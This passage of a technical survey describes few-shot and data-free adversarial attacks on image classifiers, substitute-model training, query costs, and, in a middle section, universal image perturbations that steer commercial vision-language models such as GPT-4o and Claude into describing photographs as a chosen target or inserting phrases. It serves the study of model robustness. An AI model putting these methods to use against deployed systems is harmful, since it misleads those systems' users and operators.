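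A perturbation just large enough to fool a classifier on four images may be too small for a fifth. In the linear classifier described earlier, a fixed perturbation lowers every score by the same amount. Suppose the attacker has four inputs of class A with scores of 1, 2, 2.5 and 3. The smallest perturbation that changes all four labels lowers scores by just over 3, so a new input with a score of 4 keeps its label. The attack would still generalise well. A new input from the same distribution has a one-in-five chance of having the highest score of the five, so the perturbation would fool the classifier on it about four times in five.

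The rate of under 30% is far worse than that, so size is probably not the main problem. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and PGD can adjust all of them to find a perturbation that works on only four images. Many perturbations do, and the formula does not favour the ones that also work on other images.

### Practising on other tasks

Zhao and colleagues treat the attack as a few-shot learning problem. Each task has a support set S, with two images from each of two classes, and a query set Q of other images from the same classes. An inner loop fits a perturbation to S, and an outer loop tests it on Q and uses the result to improve the fitting procedure.

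The simpler version uses model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which learns a good starting point, here a starting perturbation v₀:

- Inner loop: starting from v₀, take K steps of the form vₖ = vₖ₋₁ − a · ∇f(vₖ₋₁; S), where a is the step size.
- Outer loop: choose v₀ to minimize the average of f(v_K; Q) over all tasks.

A starting point that leads to a perfect fit on S but fails on Q has a high loss, so the outer loop moves away from it.

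The drawback is that v₀ has the shape of an image. The handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset have 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 values, so a starting point learned on digits does not fit the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture. Zhao and colleagues therefore start from a random perturbation and learn the update rule instead. A small recurrent network R, with weights φ, replaces the gradient step:

(Δₖ, hₖ) = R(∇f(vₖ₋₁; S), hₖ₋₁), and then vₖ = vₖ₋₁ − Δₖ

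Here Δₖ is the change to the perturbation, and hₖ is the network's memory of earlier steps. The outer loop chooses φ to minimize the average over tasks of a weighted sum of f(vₖ; Q) over the steps. R has only ten hidden units, and a separate copy of it, with the same weights, handles each pixel value. An image with more pixels needs more copies, so one learned optimizer works for both datasets.

The experiments were black-box, so the attacker had to estimate the gradient from the model's outputs. The attacker adds small random changes to v, records how much f changes for each, and averages the random changes weighted by those differences. With n random changes, each step takes n + 1 model queries per image. If n were 20, 200 steps on four images would take 16,800 queries, so the attack needs few images but many queries.

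In the first test, the learned methods were trained only on MNIST digits, against the small network LeNet-5. The table gives success rates on unseen images after 200 steps, across 100 new tasks.

| Method | Digits, LeNet-5 | CIFAR-10, LeNet | CIFAR-10, VGG-11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Singular vectors | 63% | 42% | 38% |
| MAML | 100% | not applicable | not applicable |
| Learned optimizer, ordinary training | 100% | 40% | 36% |
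| Learned optimizer, tested on unseen images in training | 100% | 50% | 48% |

The last two rows differ in the outer loop. Ordinary training scores the optimizer on the same images it fits, and Zhao and colleagues gave it the query images as extra fitting data, so that both versions had the same number. Scoring on unseen images was worth 10 to 12 points on the new dataset. They also prove that the gradients of the two outer loops differ by at most

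√2 · G · σ · √(1/|S| + 1/|Q|)

where G bounds the size of the gradients, σ² bounds their variance, and |S| and |Q| are the numbers of images. With four images in each set, the bound equals Gσ. With 400 in each, it is a tenth of that. The bound shows that the choice of outer loop stops mattering when images are plentiful. Because it is only an upper limit, it does not prove that the choice matters with four images, and the case for that rests on the experiment.

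When trained on both datasets, the new optimizer reached 100% attack success on unseen images from either dataset within 100 steps. MAML, which needed a separate starting point for each dataset, reached 75% on digits and 96% on CIFAR-10, and the ordinary learned optimizer reached 77% and 95%. The new optimizer also needed 24% to 37% fewer steps than the other two methods to reach 100%, and its perturbations were slightly smaller.

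These are large gains over PGD, but they require practice beforehand. Zhao and colleagues generated 1,000 practice tasks from each dataset. With four images in each of a task's two sets, practice can take up to 8,000 images per dataset. The attack is few-shot only for someone who already has a trained optimizer. If the practice images come from a different dataset, the advantage over the singular-vector method, which needs no practice, shrinks to 8 to 10 points. The perturbations also had to work on only two classes at a time, which is much easier than fooling a classifier on all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

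### Generator networks

Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, also train a network to make perturbations, but on one victim model and a single pool of images. The generator turns 100 random numbers into a perturbation. The attacker scales the perturbation to the budget, adds it to a batch of images and runs the victim model on them. The loss is the log-probability of the original label minus that of the most likely other label, plus a penalty on the perturbation's size. Its gradient passes back through the victim model and into the generator's weights. The generator never receives an image as input, so its output has to work for all of them. Different random numbers give different perturbations, and this variety barely reduced the attack's success.

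Hayes and Danezis trained a perturbation generator on growing shares of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and attacked a ResNet-101 classifier. They measured success by the classifier's error rate, which was 6.25% on clean images. Perturbations learned from 50 images, five per class, raised the error rate on validation images to 17.1%, an increase of about 11 points. The rate reached 80.2% with a fifth of the training set and 85.1% with all of it.

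SVD-Universal, by contrast, gained almost nothing from using more than 100 CIFAR-10 images. Once there are enough images to identify the direction they share, adding more barely changes it, so the success rate levels off early, often at a low value. The generator's loss depends directly on whether labels change, and here, changing an image further no longer lowers the loss once its label is wrong. With 50 images, the generator can reach a low loss by using quirks of those 50, as PGD did with four. More images rule out more of these quirks, so the success rate can rise much higher.

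The amount of training may matter as well. Hayes and Danezis list 500 passes through the data in batches of 128 for CIFAR-10. If they kept that schedule for the smaller sets, a generator with 50 images received 500 updates, and one with 10,000 images received about 39,000. Weng and colleagues showed with 100 images that generators do not always need thousands. Hayes and Danezis conclude that the number of samples has no significant effect, which their results support above a fifth of the training set but not at 50 images.

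The perturbations also work on other classifiers, but less well than Hayes and Danezis's comparison suggests. A generator trained against VGG-19 fooled ResNet-101 on 61.2% of images, which they compare with its 66.6% on VGG-19. A generator trained directly against ResNet-101 fooled it on 85.1% of images, about 24 percentage points more than the VGG-19 generator did.

### Attacks that use no images

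*Fast Feature Fool* uses the network's own filters in place of the images. The attacker feeds a random pattern into the network by itself and adjusts it to maximize the product of the convolutional layers' average responses, clipping it to the perturbation budget after each step. The product cannot grow large if one layer barely responds, so the pattern has to disturb them all. When the attacker adds the finished pattern to a photograph, the spurious responses are meant to drown out the useful ones.

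The training data still influences the attack indirectly, through the filters it shaped, which may explain why such a perturbation depends less on one particular dataset. On VGG-16, *Fast Feature Fool*'s fooling rate changed by 4.0 points when the victim was the same design trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet, while the iterative method's rate changed by 18.9 points. However, *Fast Feature Fool* fooled VGG-16 on only 47.1% of images to begin with, and the iterative method would still be ahead even after a drop of 18.9 points.

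Random noise looks nothing like a photograph, which limits what an attacker can learn by optimizing on it. Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, noticed that a universal perturbation contains more varied content than its overall label suggests. A classifier labelled one whole perturbation as a safe, but labelled regions cut from it as brain coral, a puck and a slot machine. Their method uses such regions in place of photographs:

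1. Add random noise to the current perturbation v and treat the result as a picture.
2. Cut out random regions and enlarge each to full size, which gives ten pictures.
3. Rotate, rescale or shuffle each picture at random.
4. Add v to each picture and measure how strongly the convolutional layers respond, giving more weight to pictures on which v has had the least effect so far.
5. Change v to increase these responses, clip it to the budget, and return to step 1.

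The table compares fooling rates on the ImageNet validation set, at a max-norm budget of 10 on the 0-to-255 scale. The last column shows SGA-UAP, a recent gradient method that does use ImageNet images.

| Network | *Fast Feature Fool*, no images | Lee and colleagues, no images | SGA-UAP, with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 80.9% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 56.4% | 81.4% | 92.1% |
| VGG-16 | 47.1% | 96.3% | 98.4% |
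| VGG-19 | 43.6% | 94.7% | 97.7% |
| ResNet-152 | not tested | 85.7% | 94.0% |

Attackers with no images now do about six points worse on average. On ResNet-152, Lee and colleagues did slightly better with no images than Zhang, Xu and colleagues did with 500 images at the same budget.

Perturbations computed without images even worked better on other networks. Those that Lee and colleagues computed on ResNet-152 fooled the other four networks on 77.7% of images on average, compared with 69.1% for SGA-UAP. The image-free method also did better from three of the other four starting networks. One possible reason is that fitting a perturbation to real images also fits it to the exact decision boundaries of one network.

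"Data-free" attacks use no data in the optimization, but other steps can still use data. *Fast Feature Fool* may stop when the fooling rate peaks on a small set of held-out images, and Lee and colleagues chose their settings using the ImageNet training set. Both attacks also need the full weights of either the victim network or a substitute.

### Universal attacks on vision-language models

A vision-language model takes pictures and text and answers in text. Many of these models use an image encoder from CLIP, a family of paired image and text encoders that turn a picture and its matching caption into similar lists of numbers. Anyone can download CLIP encoders, so an attacker can use them to compute a perturbation that may transfer to a commercial product.

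Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, did this with few images and a harder aim. Their perturbation has to make the victim model describe any photograph as if it were one chosen target image. For each of 100 target images, they fitted one perturbation to at most 20 photographs and tested it on 30 others. The attack succeeds if the victim's descriptions of the altered photograph and of the target image get a similarity score above 0.3 from a language model. The perturbation budget was 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, larger than in the classifier experiments above.

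The gap that Zhao and colleagues found on small pictures reappears here. An earlier attack that computes a separate perturbation for each photograph succeeded on 93.0% of photographs against GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. When Lu and colleagues added the same perturbations to other photographs, the rate was 3.3%. Their own attack did better, and the gap between seen and unseen photographs narrowed as they fitted it to more of them:

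| Photographs fitted | GPT-4o, seen | GPT-4o, unseen | Claude, seen | Claude, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.0% | 9.0% | 15.0% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 98.0% | 27.0% | 28.0% | 7.7% |
| 10 | 87.0% | 42.3% | 23.0% | 12.8% |
| 20 | 85.5% | 61.7% | 25.0% | 15.0% |

Results on Google's Gemini 2.0 were close to those on GPT-4o. On Anthropic's Claude, the attack rarely worked even on the photographs used for fitting, so the main obstacle there was transfer between models, not the number of photographs.

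At each step, the attack raises the similarity between the encoders' features for an altered photograph and for the target image. Earlier attacks compared the photograph with one random crop of the target, which makes the gradient noisy. Lu and colleagues average over several crops, which is one of the two parts of the method that matter most for working with few photographs. They prove that using m independent crops reduces the variance of the gradient by a factor of m. Against GPT-4o, two crops gave 42.0% on unseen photographs, four gave 61.7% and eight gave 64.7%.

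The other part is a learned starting perturbation, as in MAML. The attacker fits perturbations for several targets from a shared starting point, moves that point towards their average, and repeats. After 50 passes over the photographs, the attack reached 54.7% on unseen photographs from the learned starting point and 25.0% from zero. After 300 passes the rates were 61.7% and 52.0%, so the learned starting point mostly saved time, though it kept some advantage. Unlike the outer loop of Zhao and colleagues, this procedure does not test the result on unseen images. The targets used to learn the starting point also come from the same pool as the final targets, although Lu and colleagues report that the starting point works well for new targets too.

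Other recent attacks on these models use far more data. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) use ImageNet as a stand-in for the victim's images and focus on the number of substitute models. At each step, they attack only a few of 16, 32 or 64 CLIP encoders, favouring those the perturbation has fooled least and those it has rarely attacked. A single perturbation worked across datasets, encoders and tasks such as captioning and answering questions about images, and having more encoders to choose from made the attack more successful.

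*LAMP* (Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues, 2026) trains two perturbations on 17,000 samples using one open model, Mantis-CLIP. It targets prompts that contain several images, only some of which the attacker controls, and part of its loss makes the model pay more attention to the altered images while processing the clean ones. The average success rate over seven models and five benchmarks was 75.8%, against 56.3% for the best earlier attack in each setting. The rate was lowest, at 71.9%, on Mantis-CLIP and one close relative, and reached 79.9% on a model the attack had never used. The paper defines success as an incorrect output. If this includes questions the model would have got wrong anyway, less accurate models look more vulnerable, which could explain these differences between models.

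Perturbations usually work less well on models they were not made for. In *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Bai and Huang (2026) used Flickr30K, a set of about 32,000 captioned photographs, to train an attack on systems that match pictures with captions. The attack changes the picture and replaces one word of the text. In the picture-to-caption direction, it succeeded 90.6% of the time on the CLIP encoder used for training, 76.6% on a CLIP encoder with a different design, and 41.0% on ALBEF, a model from outside the CLIP family. Much of the success on ALBEF came from the replaced word. In the caption-to-picture direction, the picture perturbation alone succeeded 21% of the time and the word alone 58%. Transfer between the two CLIP encoders was also uneven, as an attack made on the second succeeded only 37.7% of the time on the first.

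A perturbation can disturb a model without producing the answer the attacker wants. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) combined two published attacks to make noise meant to insert a chosen phrase into the answers of four open models. They derived the noise from an image optimized to work across many user questions, and added the same noise to different photographs. Across 6,615 pairs of answers with and without the noise, 66.4% differed, but only 0.756% contained anything related to the chosen phrase, and two contained it word for word. The few successes were mostly on screenshots and pictures of documents, where models already tend to copy out text.

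Lu and colleagues' results show a milder version of this problem. With 20 photographs, 61.7% of GPT-4o's descriptions passed their similarity test, but only 9.9% contained all three keywords for the target image.

The results behind the 66.4% also differed sharply between models. The noise changed more than 99% of answers on three of the four models but none of the 2,205 on BLIP-2, although BLIP-2 was among the models used to compute it. Liu and Lao suggest three possible causes. The step that turns the optimized image into noise may erase what affects BLIP-2, BLIP-2 may lose the noise when it shrinks and compresses the picture, or the other models may have dominated the optimization. They propose an experiment to distinguish these explanations but have not run it.

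## Substitute models trained from a few examples

Lu and colleagues used public CLIP encoders to attack GPT-4o. An attacker who finds no suitable public model has to train a substitute and hope that attacks on it transfer to the victim. Training requires examples, and it also requires queries to the victim if the victim's answers serve as labels. An attacker can use fewer examples by making more queries, or fewer queries by using more examples.

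### Why adversarial examples transfer

Adversarial examples do not transfer reliably between models. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that the share that transfers ranges from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models, the dataset and other factors.

The linear classifier from the first section shows why an imperfect copy can be enough. To attack it with FGSM, the attacker needs only the signs of its 1,000 weights. With every sign right, the score drops by the full 5. With 80% right, 800 features push the score down and 200 push it up, so it drops by 3. With 60% right the drop is 1, and with 50%, the same as guessing, it is zero. A substitute that gets most of the signs right can therefore fool the victim on inputs near the boundary, even if the sizes of its weights are wrong.

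Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, tested whether deep networks agree in this way. For 10,000 images of handwritten digits, they recorded the sign of the gradient at every pixel for a victim network and several substitutes, then ran a chi-square test of whether the victim's and substitutes' signs were independent. Random signs scored 596, while the substitutes scored between 61,403 and 88,813, so the signs were clearly related. The signs agreed most often near the centre of the image, where the digits are. The substitute with the lowest score had the highest transfer rate, so the score does not predict how well an attack will transfer.

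One reason for this agreement may be that the models learned from the same data. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues argue in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) that two networks that learn the same data well end up representing it similarly, even with different weights. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) explains transfer more specifically. Networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap, and an attack can use one feature to disturb another. The best attack direction depends only on the inner products between the feature vectors. Rotation doesn't change these products, so two networks whose features differ only by a rotation have the same best attack directions. In the paper's experiments, 98% of attacks transferred when all the input features were correlated, which led different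 networks to arrange them alike, compared with 33% when features were correlated in pairs and 5% when they were uncorrelated.

*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that transfer between larger models, in this case detectors of faked images, also depends heavily on what the two models have in common. A shared base network mattered more for one attack, and shared pretraining and training data mattered more for another. The study did not measure gradients or internal features, so its explanations are tentative.

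Adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples made against it, also changes which perturbations transfer. According to *Defense That Attacks* (2025), adversarially trained models rely on whole objects more than on local textures. Because many models use such features, perturbations that disrupt these features transfer widely. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also reports that adversarially trained models share weaknesses. Even plain PGD transferred among them in its tests, but transfer between them and ordinary models was weak. *RobustBlack* (2024) lists several further theories, including the smoothness of the loss and patterns in the data that predict the label but that people cannot perceive, but no single theory accounts for all of these findings.

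### Growing a training set from 100 digits

Papernot and colleagues attacked a digit classifier that MetaMind, a commercial service, had trained on 50,000 images. The attacker could see only the label it returned for each image. Their procedure makes most of the training images artificially:

1. Collect a small starting set, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Send each new image to the victim and record the label.
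3. Train the substitute on all the images and labels so far.
4. For each image x, take the row of the Jacobian of the substitute's output that belongs to the victim's label, and make a new image, x + 0.1 · sign(row).
5. Add the new images to the set and return to step 2.

If the row's entries for three pixels are 0.4, −0.2 and 0.1, step 4 brightens the first and third by 0.1 and darkens the second by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is meant to place new images where the substitute's output changes quickly, because the victim's answers are most useful there. Papernot and colleagues also tried random noise in place of these images, but the substitutes learned nothing from it, probably because noise does not resemble digits.

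The set doubles each round because each image produces one new image. A starting set of n images grows to n · 2^r after r rounds. Only the new images need labels, so the total number of model queries equals the size of the set. The table shows two starting sets, one of 100 digits the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad and one of 150 from the standard test collection.

| Round | Queries, from 100 drawn digits | Substitute's accuracy | Queries, from 150 test digits | Substitute's accuracy |
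|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 18.7% | 150 | 24.9% |
| 1 | 200 | 19.9% | 300 | 41.4% |
| 2 | 400 | 29.8% | 600 | 65.4% |
| 3 | 800 | 36.9% | 1,200 | 74.9% |
| 4 | 1,600 | 40.6% | 2,400 | 80.4% |
| 5 | 3,200 | 57.0% | 4,800 | 79.2% |
| 6 | 6,400 | 67.0% | 9,600 | 81.2% |

Both substitutes were much less accurate than the victim, which got 95% right. Even so, FGSM examples made on them fooled the victim 78.7% of the time when the substitute started from the drawn digits and 84.2% when it started from the test digits. The rate was less than six points lower with the drawn digits, even though they had no connection to the victim's dataset. Each pixel could change by up to 0.3, or about 76 of the 255 grey levels, which is large but leaves a digit readable.

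With harder images, the doubling produces large training sets. For a classifier of 43 kinds of traffic sign, Papernot and colleagues started from 500 or 1,000 images and again ran six rounds. By the same formula, 1,000 images grow to 64,000, more than the 35,000 used to train the victim. Transfer rates at a budget of 0.3 were between 64% and 69%. The substitute that started from 500 images was less accurate than the others, but its adversarial examples transferred at least as well.

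Two refinements cut the number of queries. After the first few rounds, reservoir sampling makes new images from only a fixed number of randomly chosen existing ones. With 100 starting images, three ordinary rounds and 400 new images in each later round, ten rounds take 800 + 7 × 400 = 3,600 queries instead of 102,400. The second refinement reverses the sign of the step every few rounds. A positive step raises the substitute's score for the victim's label, while a negative step lowers it and moves the image towards other classes. After nine rounds, a substitute trained with sign reversal matched a victim network's labels on 89% of test images, compared with 78% without it. Adding reservoir sampling reduced the match to 83%.

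With both refinements and 2,000 queries, Papernot and colleagues fooled digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google on 92% to 98% of images. Without the refinements, they fooled Amazon's on 96% and Google's on 89% with 800 queries and a logistic regression substitute. Amazon's classifier was also a logistic regression, which helps explain the high rate. A companion paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), reports that neural networks and logistic regression can serve as substitutes for every type of model it studied except decision trees.

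Papernot and colleagues say that the substitute's architecture has a limited effect, but in one comparison at a budget of 0.4, transfer rates ranged from 43% to 76%. A substitute that copied the victim's design had the highest rate, and removing all the convolutional layers caused the largest drop. An attacker who knows that the victim classifies images would keep those layers.

A substitute can work better than a direct attack on the victim's own gradients. Papernot and colleagues adversarially trained a digit classifier with a budget of 0.15 and attacked it with a budget of 0.3. FGSM examples computed on the victim fooled it 10% of the time, while those computed on a substitute fooled it 39% of the time. The training had made the victim's gradients uninformative near each input without making its answers stable, a failure called gradient masking. When the victim was trained with a budget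 of 0.3 instead, the substitute's examples fooled it only 1.3% of the time.

### Attacking without any model queries

In Li and colleagues' no-box setting, the attacker cannot query the victim model for labels, so they cannot grow the dataset this way. The attacker trains a new substitute for each image they want to change, using that image and at most 19 others from two classes.

An ordinary classifier fails here because it overfits. Its only training signal is 20 binary labels, which a deep network can fit without learning what distinguishes the classes. Li and colleagues found that such networks quickly fitted their training images but averaged only 68% accuracy for VGG and 64% for ResNet on new ones, where guessing would give 50%. Dropout, weight decay and altered copies of the images helped only a little. Adversarial examples made on these networks hardly transferred to other models.

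Li and colleagues therefore use auto-encoders, which turn an image into a compact code and then turn the code back into an image. An auto-encoder can learn about edges and textures from very few pictures, but nothing in its task makes it separate the classes. They tried three training objectives meant to supply what is missing:

- **Rotation:** the network receives an image turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and must produce the upright version.
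- **Jigsaw:** it receives an image cut into four shuffled tiles and must put them back in order.
- **Prototypes:** it must turn every image of a class into one chosen photograph of that class.

The first two need no class labels and share one loss, the average over the images of

‖D(E(T(x))) − x‖²

where T rotates or shuffles the image, E is the encoder and D the decoder. In the prototype version there is no T, and the chosen photograph for the class replaces the final x. If the network turns every dog into dog photo A and every cat into cat photo B, it must have learned to tell dogs from cats. Several decoders, each with its own pair of photographs, provide more to learn from.

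An auto-encoder returns an image rather than a label, so the attack needs a different loss. Li and colleagues compute a probability from the distances between the output and the prototypes. With two prototypes, if the squared distance is 1 to the correct one and 3 to the other, the probability of the correct class is e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻³), or 88%. The attacker changes the input to reduce this probability, using 200 steps of iterative FGSM. Another 100 steps push the encoder's output further in the direction it moved during the first 200.

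The table shows the average accuracy of eight ImageNet classifiers on the altered images, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. Their accuracy on the unaltered images was 87.6%.

| Substitute | Training images | Accuracy, budget 0.1 | Accuracy, budget 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 20 | 81.3% | 81.6% |
| Plain auto-encoder | 20 | 57.8% | 65.1% |
| Jigsaw | 20 | 46.0% | 54.4% |
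| Rotation | 20 | 45.4% | 53.4% |
| Prototypes, one decoder | 20 | 33.9% | 45.7% |
| Prototypes, 20 decoders | 20 | 31.3% | 43.1% |
| Classifier trained on ImageNet | 1,200,000 | 36.3% | 39.2% |

At a perturbation budget of 0.1, the best 20-image substitute beat a ResNet-50 trained on the same 1.2 million images as the victims. At 0.08 the full-data substitute did better, so the few-shot attack seems to depend more on large perturbations. The comparison may also favour the auto-encoders, because Li and colleagues describe 300 steps of iterative FGSM for the full-data substitute and do not mention the second stage used with the auto-encoders.

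The attack also worked against a commercial celebrity-recognition system from Clarifai. With each substitute trained on ten face photographs of two people, it cut the system's accuracy from 100% to 15.4% at a perturbation budget of 0.1 and to 33.7% at 0.08. Using a face-recognition network trained on millions of images as the substitute cut accuracy to 14.3% and 21.9% at the same budgets. On ImageNet, the attack still worked reasonably well with ten images, or even two. It requires a lot of computation, since every adversarial example takes up to 15,000 training steps on a new substitute.

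*Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks* keeps the ordinary classifier but attacks only its early layers. Earlier research showed that a network trained on a few heavily altered images learns early layers much like those of a network trained on millions. The attacker changes an image until its early-layer features resemble those of an image from another class. The accuracy of seven ImageNet classifiers fell from 67% to 41% when the attack targeted the substitute's output, and to 26% when the same optimizer targeted its early layers.

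The early layers still differ somewhat from the victim's, and the paper's full method allows for this difference. Suppose the victim's first-layer weights are W + WA, where W is the substitute's weight matrix and A is an unknown matrix. Then

(W + WA)x = W(x + Ax)

so a difference in weights has the same effect as a small shift in the input. The attacker does not know the shift, but can search for the one within a set limit that hurts the attack most, then adjust the perturbation to succeed in spite of it. With one image per class, this method's success rate was only about three points below that of substitutes trained on the complete data. For all of ImageNet, one image per class means 1,000 images, fifty times what Li and colleagues allow.

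### One hundred model queries for several tasks

*Multi-task Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Model with Few-shot Queries* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents CEMA, an attack on systems that perform several tasks on the same text, such as naming its emotion and translating it. The attacker sees only the final outputs, which may be labels or sentences. A substitute that imitated every task would need a lot of data, so CEMA trains its substitute to answer a single yes-or-no question that is supposed to underlie all the tasks.

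Wang and colleagues explain this with pictures of birds and cats. One task asks whether the animal is a mammal, another whether it can fly and a third how many legs it has. A picture altered to make a cat look like something other than a cat to the substitute is likely to change all three answers. To find such a division without labels, CEMA proceeds as follows:

1. Send 100 texts to the victim and collect its outputs for every task.
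2. Turn each text and its outputs into lists of numbers with a public language model, and join the lists.
3. Sort the 100 joined lists into two clusters, and use the cluster as the text's label.
4. Train a small classifier on the texts and cluster labels. Train six more, each on a random 80% of them.
5. For each text to attack, run three published text attacks on the first classifier, and discard any result whose computed similarity to the original is below 0.8.
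6. Keep the candidate that fools most of the six other classifiers.

The attacker queries the victim only in the first step, because the later attacks are white-box and run on the substitute. The total is therefore 100 queries, however many texts the attacker alters.

Wang and colleagues tested CEMA against sentiment and emotion classifiers on two collections, of 2,210 and 2,000 texts. Its success rate was between 60% and 81%. Eight other attacks, each allowed up to 55 queries per text, used between 15,000 and 83,000 queries in all, and the best of them in each test reached 38% to 47%.

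The translation tests used BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 1 by its word overlap with a reference translation, so a lower score means more damage. CEMA lowered BLEU to between 0.14 and 0.23 on two open translation models, though three rival attacks did more damage to one of them on the emotion texts. On the commercial services of Baidu and Alibaba, CEMA lowered BLEU to between 0.15 and 0.35.

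CEMA was less effective against large language models. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, both now old models, to classify and translate each text, CEMA changed 32% to 39% of the classifications. Deleting the last letter of a random 40% of the words changed 14% to 18%, and needed no queries and no substitute model.

Most of CEMA's lead over rival attacks comes from trying three attacks and choosing among the results. With only one, its average success rate across the classifiers drops from 68% to 37%, about the level of the better rivals, though it still uses fewer queries. The next table gives the averages for other query budgets.

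| Model queries | Success rate, classification | BLEU, translation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43% | 0.22 |
| 50 | 60% | 0.19 |
| 100 | 68% | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 77% | 0.14 |
| 2,000 | 81% | 0.13 |

Going from 10 to 100 queries adds 25 points, and going from 100 to 2,000 adds 13. The 100 texts in these tests came from the texts under attack. When Wang and colleagues replaced them with texts from the other collection, the average success rate fell from 68% to 54%.

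### What model queries cost

An attacker can also skip the substitute and search for each adversarial example by querying the victim directly. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, this avoids the large upfront work of training a substitute but takes longer for each example. One of CEMA's strongest rivals, a label-only attack called HQA, made 64,864 queries on the 2,210 texts in one test, or about 29 per text. CEMA makes 100 queries in total, fewer than HQA's average for four texts.

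On images, direct search takes far more queries. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) gives a usual range of 10,000 to 50,000 when the attacker wants a particular wrong label and sees only labels. NIST gives a figure of under 1,000 for recent methods, which shows how much the number of queries depends on the attacker's aim and on what the system returns.

Combining the two approaches can avoid most of these queries. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* computed a perturbation on CLIP and used it as the starting point for a label-only search against a ResNet-50. This reduced the average number of queries from 10,522 to 2,350. Half of the images needed no more than 12 queries, so the other half must have needed about 4,700 on average.

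*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) uses substitutes both to start the search and to guide it, and finds that several substitutes work better than one. Two adversarially trained substitutes gave the best results against adversarially trained victims, which fits the finding that such models share weaknesses. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) reviews other methods in this family, which first train a separate model of what successful perturbations look like. These methods save queries by using more data and computation beforehand.

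For text, *OASIS* (2026) makes the query limit part of the attack's definition. The altered text must change the label within set limits on the share of words changed, the similarity to the original, and the total queries to the victim model. *OASIS* runs several existing attacks in a fixed order, and each may use only the queries left over from the earlier ones.

Query limits matter less when the victim model runs on the attacker's own device. In *Towards Black-box Attacks on Deep Learning Apps*, Cao, Fan and colleagues (2021) collected images from the web and public datasets and had the models inside ten Android apps label them. These calls are free, so the training set for a substitute could be as large as ImageNet. The attacks had an average success rate of 66.6% on images the apps had classified correctly.

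### Few examples against the full training data

Substitutes trained on the victim's full data look strong partly because researchers test them under favourable conditions. Jalwana and colleagues reviewed 18 published attacks and found that the substitute and the victim had overlapping training data in most of them and the same classes in nearly all. They list the attack by Papernot and colleagues as one of the few without shared training data, though its substitute and victim had the same classes.

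To remove this advantage, Jalwana and colleagues trained each substitute to recognise a single class, using about 1,000 web images per class, and attacked standard ImageNet classifiers with the substitutes. This lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 11 to 21 points on average. Li and colleagues lowered accuracy by 56 points with only 20 images per substitute, but their images came from ImageNet's validation set. The two studies also used different attacks, so the source of the images may explain only part of the gap.

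*SoK* (2023), a survey of black-box attacks, classifies the attacker's data by how much it overlaps with the victim's. Complete overlap includes fresh samples from the same source, so by this standard even a small dataset can give the attacker a large advantage. The survey considers zero overlap the closest match to attacks on commercial systems, whose training data is secret, and notes that attacks can be much weaker without a high overlap.

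## Attacks on classifiers that learn from a few labelled examples

The models attacked so far learned their tasks from large datasets, while the attacker had little data. A few-shot classifier learns each new task from only a handful of labelled examples, so an attacker who alters even one of them may change how the model labels every later input in that task.

### Ways, shots and prototypes

A few-shot task has a number of classes, called ways, and a number of labelled examples per class, called shots. The support set of a 5-way 5-shot task therefore has 25 labelled images, from which the model learns to label the query set. Developers first train an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers called its features, on many classes that do not appear in the task.

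Some few-shot classifiers fine-tune a new output layer on the support set, and others learn a general procedure for adapting to a task. A third family only measures distances. The simplest of these is the prototypical network:

1. Encode every support image.
2. Average the features of each class. This average is the class's prototype.
3. Encode the query image and give it the label of the nearest prototype.

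Suppose the features consist of a single number, and a 2-way 5-shot task has these support features:

- Class A: 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the prototype is 2.
- Class B: 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, so the prototype is 8.

A query image with feature 4 is 2 away from A's prototype and 4 away from B's, so the classifier labels it A. The attacker alters one image of class A so that its feature changes from 2 to −10, which moves A's prototype to (0 + 1 − 10 + 3 + 4)/5 = −0.4. The query image is now 4.4 away from A's prototype and still 4 away from B's, so the classifier labels it B, although the attacker did not change the query image.

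The boundary lies halfway between the prototypes, so it moves from 5 to 3.8, and the model changes its label for every query image whose feature lies between those values. Averaging weakens the attack, because the prototype moved by only 2.4 when the altered feature moved by 12. In a one-shot task, the prototype would have moved by 12 as well. More shots therefore protect the model against an attacker who can alter a fixed number of images, but not against one who can alter a fixed share of them.

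### Altering the query image or the support set

Let g be the procedure that turns a support set with images x and labels y into a classifier, and let f(x\*, g(x, y)) be that classifier's output for a query image x\* with correct label y\*. An attack on the query set is an ordinary adversarial example:

maximize L(f(x\* + d, g(x, y)), y\*) subject to ‖d‖ ≤ e

The attacker waits until the model has learned the task and changes one input. In an attack on the support set, the perturbation moves inside g:

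maximize L(f(x\*, g(x + d, y)), y\*) subject to ‖d‖ ≤ e

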